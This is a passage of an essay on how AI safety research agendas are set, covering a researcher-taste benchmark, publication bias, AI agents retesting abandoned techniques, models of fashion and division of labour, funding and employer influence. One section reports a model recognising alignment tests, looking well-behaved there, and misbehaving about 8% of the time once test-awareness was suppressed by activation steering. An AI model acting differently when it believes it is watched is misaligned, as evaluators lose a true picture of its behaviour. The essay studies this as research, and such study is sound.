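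The team began with 93 research proposals by people at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have led to these proposals, and the team edited the questions and added some of its own. The model then wrote 135 new proposals in answer to 45 of the questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and reported how confident they were. Four researchers judged each set of three proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The team measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

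Before discussion, researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, they agreed 68% of the time on judgements they felt strongly confident about. Both discussion and strong confidence seem to matter. Researchers agreed 59% of the time on confident judgements made before discussion, and only 49% of the time after discussion when the team included judgements of every confidence level. The 68% comes from just 58 comparisons, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

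The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for which a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points. Agreement on these pairs was 77%, partly because the filter removed close calls. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time. Nearly all the others did no better than chance, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which is strong at many other tasks. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

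The models did poorly partly because they tended to choose the proposal that best answered the original question, although their instructions told them not to concentrate on this. When the team hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, so the gap between models and people may not last long.

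Baig and colleagues analysed 129 disagreements from recorded discussions and found that 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. Discussion can correct that, but it can't settle whether an untried technique will work.

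One researcher favoured a simple project as a necessary first step, but a colleague marked it down for lack of novelty. When AI models rated which proposal in each of the benchmark's pairs was newer, their ratings correlated moderately with the researchers' choices (0.36 to 0.51). Their ratings of importance had correlations of only 0.07 to 0.23. If the models can recognise novelty, this suggests that researchers reward it, which would put a proposal to retry a dropped method at a disadvantage.

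TASTE shows that researchers share some judgements about proposals, at least when they are confident and have talked them through. It doesn't show that the shared judgements are right, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which succeeded. A panel of AI researchers in 1975 would probably have agreed that neural networks were a poor choice. Participants in the study considered only short empirical projects and never had to say whether to abandon one that was going badly, a decision that may need a different skill.

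*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) gives another reason not to equate agreement with good taste. In it, 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers and preferred those that resembled their own ideas.

### Results nobody publishes

All of these judgements depend on seeing the failures as well as the successes. In the earlier example, one success raises a method's chance of being useful from 50% to 89%. If five other teams tried the method independently and failed, the chance is only about 45%, but a reader who sees only the published success would still put it at 89%.

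In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (2014), Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits studied how results go missing by following 221 survey experiments that were on record whatever their outcome. Researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the experiments that found nothing, compared with about 4% of those with strong results. Most of the missing results were therefore lost before any journal could reject them.

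Machine learning researchers have tried to create venues for such results. A workshop series called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which began in 2020, invites papers on ideas that should have worked but didn't. Some psychology journals have gone further with registered reports, agreeing to publish a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the result. In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues found that 44% of registered reports supported their main hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. The two groups of studies may have differed in other ways, but the gap is very large.

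In AI safety, much of this work appears in blog posts. Google DeepMind published its SAE results as research notes that the team didn't think suited a paper. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (Boris the Brave, 2025) describes sabbatical projects that the author abandoned quickly but still thought had something to teach. Posts like these take much less work than a paper, which is probably why they get written at all. They are also easier to miss, and researchers have no obligation to write them.

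To be useful, a report of a failure needs enough detail for readers to judge whether the failure shares a cause with others. "We tried SAEs and they didn't work" is of little help unless the report also describes the model, the SAEs, the baseline and how hard the team tried. Redwood's retrospective was unusually helpful because it listed choices the team had made that might explain the result.

### Could AI run the retests?

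Most experiments on safety techniques run entirely on computers, so AI agents could repeat many of them. They already do a good deal of research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's models. In Wheatley's account, AI "leads" when it makes the more consequential decisions, such as which direction to take.

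METR, an independent evaluator, studied Anthropic from August to October. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, mostly because of AI. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

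Retesting a dropped technique is often a well-specified task because the method, data and baseline already exist. An agent only has to try the method again with newer models or a repaired design. Smith and colleagues pointed out that even a failed test provides a way to measure later progress, and another team's test of SAEs for removing knowledge has already become part of a standard benchmark. In the pilot example, the chance to learn more was worth about 4.4, so the pilot would not be worthwhile at a cost of 10 but would be if an AI agent reduced the cost to 1.

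Small tests also produce many false successes. Suppose agents retest 100 dropped techniques, of which only five are useful, with the same test as before. About two of the useful ones pass, and so do about five of the 95 useless ones, so a technique that passes has only about a 30% chance of being useful. A second, independent test would raise this to 77% for those that pass again. But if an agent makes the same mistake in both tests, the second pass adds very little evidence, and a person may have to check whether that happened.

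Scientists in other fields already have more ideas than they can check. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the US and UK, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. They also reported spending a lot of time verifying AI's output and leaning towards less risky research questions. Much of their backlog presumably needs physical experiments, which AI safety research mostly doesn't require, but researchers in both areas need to check results.

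Someone also has to choose which techniques to retest and decide whether a pass matters. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says its most senior staff decide which problems are worth working on. Claude is improving at smaller decisions of this kind. In an internal experiment reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement about the next step at difficult points in real research 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But feedback usually comes sooner on a next step than on the choice of a whole project.

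AI models may also be poorly suited to looking for negative results. In Evans's study, no model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, the possibility that something has no effect, while human scientists did so more freely. An analysis of 39 million papers found that claims of no effect became much rarer after ChatGPT was released, though this doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the change. Anyone who has agents retest old techniques should therefore tell them to look for evidence that a technique makes no difference, and should keep a record of the failures.

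## How far do fashion, funding and employers set the agenda?

Even if a dropped technique is cheap to retest, it won't be revived unless someone wants to run the test. Researchers need money, an employer who allows the work and some hope of a result, and most are also influenced by what their colleagues are doing. These influences often lead people to good work, but they can also draw most of a field to one method and leave too few people to notice when a rival method has improved.

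### Telling fashion from good news

Fashion here means researchers choosing a topic because others have chosen it, beyond what the evidence warrants. It is hard to distinguish from a shared response to a promising result. If fifty people take up a method the year after an impressive paper, they may all have found the paper convincing, or most of them may have followed the first few. Following others can also be reasonable. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) cites an argument that conforming can be a rough way to pool evidence that others gathered independently.

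Even perfectly rational people can produce a fad, as Zollman (2025) explains in *Beliefs and Social Networks*. Suppose a bag contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns to draw three in private and then announce which colour they think is more common. The first three people say red, and the fourth draws two blues and a red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, so the first and fourth draws together contain either three of each colour or four reds and two blues. The fourth person should therefore say red, despite having drawn mostly blue. Later players reason in much the same way, so a hundred announcements of red may rest on one or two informative draws. In laboratory versions of the game, groups waste information much as the theory predicts, though some people trust their own draw, which helps those who follow.

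Researchers can sometimes see what their colleagues work on but not why. One check is whether people leave a topic when its results disappoint. Those who chose it for its results should start to leave, while those who chose it because it was popular may stay.

### Dividing a field between rival methods

Even well-founded agreement can be a problem, because a field may do better if some of its members use a method that all of them consider inferior. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, made this precise with two methods for finding the structure of a molecule. The chance that a method succeeds depends on how many people, n, use it:

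chance = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the most the method could achieve with unlimited staff, and k sets how quickly extra staff help. The model allows at most one method to work, which keeps the algebra simple.

With 100 researchers, k = 0.1, and two methods with p = 0.6 and p = 0.3, the field has a 60% chance of success if everyone picks the better method. But 50 people would achieve almost as much with that method as 100. The best split puts about 53 people on the better method and 47 on the other, which raises the chance of success to 89%.

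Researchers who only want a prize come close to this split. If everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win, people on a crowded method face more rivals, so some of them will switch. They stop switching when about two-thirds are on the better method, and the field's chance of success is still about 89%. A field can therefore do better when its researchers compete for a prize than when they all work on the method they think is best.

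The philosopher Michael Strevens developed a similar idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). He argues that the priority rule, which gives all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first, encourages researchers to spread their efforts in a way that benefits society. His *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) examines how the rule can fail to do this and leave too many people working on fashionable ideas.

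Kitcher had already found one way to get stuck. Some methods achieve very little until enough people use them, and their chance of success follows a different formula:

chance = p × (3(n/m)² − 2(n/m)³)

where m is the number of people the method needs to reach its full potential. Suppose both methods in the example need 20 people, and all 100 researchers are using the better one. Each has a 0.6% chance of the prize. Someone who switches alone would have only about a 0.2% chance. Ten people who switch together would have a 15% chance between them, or 1.5% each. A laboratory head who can move a whole group at once is therefore useful, and an AI company can do the same, so employers can widen a field's agenda as well as narrow it.

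These results depend on researchers knowing how promising each method is and how many people use it. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a summary of work by the philosopher Michael Weisberg, reports that Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions in Kitcher's and Strevens's models and got qualitatively different behaviour. A further difficulty in AI safety is that people don't agree on what would count as success.

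### How a connected field can drop the better method

In a model Zollman published in 2010, researchers can learn how promising a method is only by using it, so they learn nothing more about a method once they all stop using it. The main result was that researchers who share everything can drop the better method too soon.

Suppose method A works 50% of the time, and a new method, B, works either 60% or 40% of the time. Three researchers each think there is a 60% chance that B is better (odds of 1.5 to 1), so they use B. Each success with B multiplies the odds that B is better by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5.

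Suppose B really is better, but the first researcher to finish ten trials has four successes and six failures. A result this bad or worse happens about one time in six. The odds that B is better fall to 1.5 / 1.5² ≈ 0.67, a 40% chance. If the researchers share results immediately, they all switch to A. They already know how often A works, so nothing they see from then on will give them a reason to return to B.

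If the other two haven't heard the news, they keep using B. If each of them gets a typical six successes in ten, the three researchers together have 16 successes and 14 failures. When they compare notes, the odds are 1.5 × 1.5² ≈ 3.4, or a 77% chance, and they all settle on B. Nobody in either version follows a fashion. In the first version, all three respond correctly to their evidence but then stop collecting more.

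Zollman's historical case is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which researchers also dropped and later revived. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined tissue from more than 1,000 patients, using a stain that shows these bacteria poorly. Palmer found no bacteria and concluded that none could live in the stomach. Most researchers turned to stomach acid as the explanation instead. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor who began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, couldn't get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall received the Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that they cause ulcers.

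Stubbornness can have the same benefit as poor communication, because stubborn researchers keep testing a method after discouraging results. Irving's persistence with debate after 2020 is an example. But in Zollman's simulations, groups that were both very stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree on anything, even after 10,000 rounds of experiments.

Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) found in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* that the benefit of poor communication also depends heavily on the model's settings. In Zollman's model, the better method worked 50.1% of the time and the other 50%. Each researcher ran 1,000 trials per round, so the better method produced one extra success on average, while luck typically moved the total by about 16. In groups of six, the advantage of limited communication fell to about 2% when the better method worked 51% of the time, and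 vanished at 53%.

Larger groups also gained less from limiting communication. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, groups in which everyone communicated reached the right answer 99.12% of the time, in an average of 20 rounds. When each researcher talked to only two others, the group was always right but needed 1,977 rounds. Rosenstock and colleagues therefore advise against restricting communication. Groups can do better by gathering more evidence or by having people test options that currently look worse.

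Researchers can fairly easily test whether a linear probe beats a sparse autoencoder at spotting harmful prompts, so the field loses little by agreeing quickly. It is much harder to find out whether debate would keep a system honest when that system is far more capable than its judges, and a few discouraging experiments could put everyone off studying it.

### What safety researchers work on

The 2025 shallow review of AI safety sorted about 700 papers, posts and other links, nearly all from the year to November 2025, into research agendas. The sections on interpretability have about 200 entries, those on evaluations (tests of what models can do or tend to do) about 180, and those on theory 65. These counts give a rough picture of the field, since some works appear more than once and the lists are selective. The table shows agendas connected with revived techniques.

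| Agenda | Works listed |
|---|---|
| Sparse coding, including SAEs | 44 |
| Data attribution, including influence functions | 12 |
| Debate | 6 |
| Safeguards around a model, including classifier guards | 6 |
| Assistance games | 5 |
| Data filtering | 4 |
| Mild optimisation, the idea behind quantilisers | 4 |

Sparse coding has more entries than any other agenda except a mixed group of attacks on current models. That looks like fashion, since Google DeepMind's team had cut back its SAE research in March 2025, though some of the other teams must have started before then, and free collections of SAEs make it easy to begin. Work on SAEs that year also included sharp criticism, such as Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison with simpler baselines. Counts from later years would be a better test of fashion's influence.

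Three large companies rely on classifier guards, yet the whole category of safeguards has six entries, probably because companies build more guards than they write papers about. Publication counts are therefore a poor measure of effort.

The share of work done inside AI companies is even harder to estimate. The review lists 54 works under Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, or about 8% of 700, but company researchers also contribute to work listed elsewhere. Its staff estimates suggest a much larger share, with the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff working on "iterative alignment", which means repeatedly adjusting a model in response to its outputs. Most of them work in the company teams that turn a newly trained model into a product, so much of their work is also ordinary product development.

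### Who pays, and how much money can change

Philanthropy pays for much of the work outside companies. Since January 2024, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

Large funders can steer the field through their calls for proposals. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million across 21 research areas, including several kinds of interpretability and alternatives to adversarial training. That July, the UK's AI Security Institute announced a fund of about £15 million whose topics included the complexity theory behind methods such as debate. Both calls covered several topics, but a researcher whose method was on neither list would have had fewer places to apply.

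Money may steer established researchers less than one would expect. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes a study by Kyle Myers of grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The study found that getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation, a small change in practice, takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. But AI safety has many newcomers, who have no laboratory or speciality to give up. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that matches newcomers with mentors, have risen about 20-fold in three years. Influencing newcomers' first choice of topic probably costs much less than changing their direction later.

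### What employers allow and encourage

Companies influence research partly by deciding what their staff may publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, which "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on". The source is anonymous and describes one company. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, felt relatively well insulated from commercial pressure but thought that would probably be different now. Companies do sometimes publish disappointing results, as Google DeepMind did with SAEs.

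In *What just happened?*, a 2026 history, Richard Ngo, a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, criticizes a culture of "pragmatic alignment", in which people accepted almost any argument that a project would have good consequences and hardly ever challenged those who misused such arguments. On his account, researchers found safety reasons for work that made AI more capable, so companies didn't need to suppress safety research.

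Ngo's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Around 2018, Christiano, Irving and Jan Leike each had a proposal for supervising work that people can't easily check (Irving's was debate), but the engineering they went on to do was mostly RLHF. That work led to OpenAI's InstructGPT models and then to ChatGPT, which also drew on a web-browsing project that some researchers had justified as a way to make models more honest. Ngo sees little in the RLHF papers that someone interested only in capability would have done differently. Debate may also have stalled partly because some of the people best placed to develop it were working mostly on RLHF.

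People often defended such work by arguing that fast progress now would use up the easy gains and prevent a sudden jump later. *What just happened?* objects that people applied this argument to algorithms, investment and public awareness in turn, each time assuming that something else would hold progress back. If people apply the argument to every input, nothing is left to hold progress back.

Christiano has defended the work on RLHF, and thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good dialogue. Ngo answers that people preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger. This shows that RLHF worked well, but not that other companies would have been slow to adopt it. Ngo is also not confident that faster progress has been bad for the world, and parts of the history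 rest on personal recollection. Any estimate of the damage is less convincing than the argument about incentives, which is that someone whose employer wants a product has a strong reason to believe that building it is good for safety.

### Should research start from today's models?

The pragmatic approach had already caused a dispute about interpretability in December 2025. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why the Google DeepMind team no longer aimed for a near-complete understanding of how a network works. The team now picks a goal that matters for future systems, then finds a "proxy task", an objective test on current models that should track progress towards that goal.

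One of Nanda's examples comes from Anthropic. In the company's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave 0% of the time, but it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on prompts that described a test and prompts that described a real user. They then subtracted the difference while the model ran:

new activations = old activations − strength × (test activations − real-user activations)

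The model misbehaved about 8% of the time when its awareness of being tested was partly suppressed. Directions found with SAEs worked no better than this simple subtraction. Nanda also said the team learned little in the first half of 2024, when it was trying to improve SAEs' reconstruction scores, and much more once it asked what SAEs could do.

Ngo replied online that choosing work for its expected impact steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone restricted themselves to plans that would produce results within ten years. Ngo wanted more research that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and worried that pragmatic interpretability would gradually shift towards producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

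Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, answered that the vast majority of the world's progress is incremental. He thought that methods such as MONA and monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could know in advance that they would work. Ngo doubted that incremental work was reliably good, and thought people needed to attempt something principled to be confident of helping. Shah replied that any part of the field, including fundamental science, might make things worse. Another participant pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that everyone was now worried about.

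The historical arguments are largely inconclusive. Newton and Darwin are famous because their curiosity led to discoveries, and few people remember those who were just as curious and found nothing. Shah could be right about most progress and still miss the rare discoveries that made it possible. In practice, the two sides are closer than they sound. Nanda still encourages researchers to explore freely for a limited time before looking for a task to validate what they found. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the work on Sonnet, explores even more freely and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check.

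Proxy tasks put some dropped techniques at a disadvantage. If a method needs more capable models, as debate did in 2018, researchers can't use current models to show that it works.

### Does the field work where work is easy?

In a December 2024 essay, alignment researcher John Wentworth offered another explanation, comparing the field to the man in the old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. The field can avoid hard problems without anyone deciding to, because people who attempt them usually have little to show for it and either switch to something easier or leave. Newcomers then learn from whoever remains.

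This kind of selection can work quickly, even if nobody changes their mind about which problems matter. Suppose 100 newcomers divide equally between hard and easy problems. Each year, 80% of those on easy problems get results and stay, compared with 20% of those on hard ones. After two years, 32 people still work on easy problems and two on hard ones.

The shallow review lists few theory entries, which fits Wentworth's account. But it could also mean that plenty of people work on theory and rarely finish a paper, since the review acknowledges that it mostly captures work that is easy to write up.

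One commenter on the pragmatic plan reversed the streetlight joke, advising people to look under the light first because they would find the keys faster if the keys were there. Problems can also become easier to study as models improve. Nanda points out that a year earlier nobody could properly study models that behave differently when tested, because the models weren't capable enough. Ngo wants more fundamental research, but thinks many of the older researchers who attempted it have given up. Wentworth could be right that the field avoids hard problems, but putting more people on them might not solve them.

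### Is the field cut off from academia?

Many safety researchers publish on their own forums, depend on the same few donors and live in the same few cities. According to the publication Transformer, this lets a small number of ideas dominate. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with academic journals and conferences. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and a longtime sceptic of mechanistic interpretability, attributes the enthusiasm for it to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked in 2024 that academics had joined in because students need advisors and funders need grant recipients.

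Zollman's model suggests why such a field might be at particular risk. Researchers in the field hear one another's results almost at once, so they can all drop a method together, but they may not hear when an outsider has repaired it.

Defenders of the arrangement mostly cite speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that publishing at even the fastest conferences takes about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science is also unreliable, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. Universities are becoming more interested in AI safety, and they were never entirely separate from it. University researchers did much of the early work on adversarial training and on the attacks that defeated other defences.

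### Keeping rival methods alive

Someone who tests an unpopular method bears the risk of failure, while everyone benefits from the result. A funder can correct this by paying for several rivals. On Kitcher's first formula, a field of N people should divide between two methods if

ln(p₁ / p₂) < k × N

With the earlier values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, this means any field of more than about seven people. Funders can also spread money too thinly. If each method needs 20 people, a field of 60 can bring three methods to full strength. If the same 60 people were split across twelve methods, each method would reach only about 16% of its potential, for a total of less than two methods at full strength. Nobody knows the real values of p and k, but fully staffing a few alternatives seems better than giving every method a small grant.

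Records of abandoned work would cost much less. The shallow review already has a "graveyard" for such work, and its compilers hope to replace the annual edition with a continuously updated one. A useful entry would say why the team stopped and what would make the method worth revisiting. Often only the team knows, so funders could require a page explaining this at the end of each grant. The entries also need checking. AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, complained that the review had listed three of its outputs under titles that didn't exist, apparently invented by a language model.

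Scheduled retests address the mistake in the three-researcher example. After the early bad luck, the researchers think B has a 40% chance of being the better method. Suppose they agree to try it 20 more times anyway. If B works only 40% of the time, they will get about two fewer successes during the retest than they would have with A. If B works 60% of the time, they will return to it after a typical result, and from then on they will get one more success in every ten trials than they would with A.

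How often to retest is less clear. Rosenstock and colleagues examined a related model in which researchers try the apparently worse option a fixed share of the time. In the hardest cases, limited communication still worked better when that share was 5%, but full communication worked better at 35%. Few fields would put a third of their effort into methods they had rejected. Retests would be wasted if nothing relevant had changed, so it makes more sense to tie them to events, such as a repaired design or a model with a new ability, and to set a date only as a reminder.
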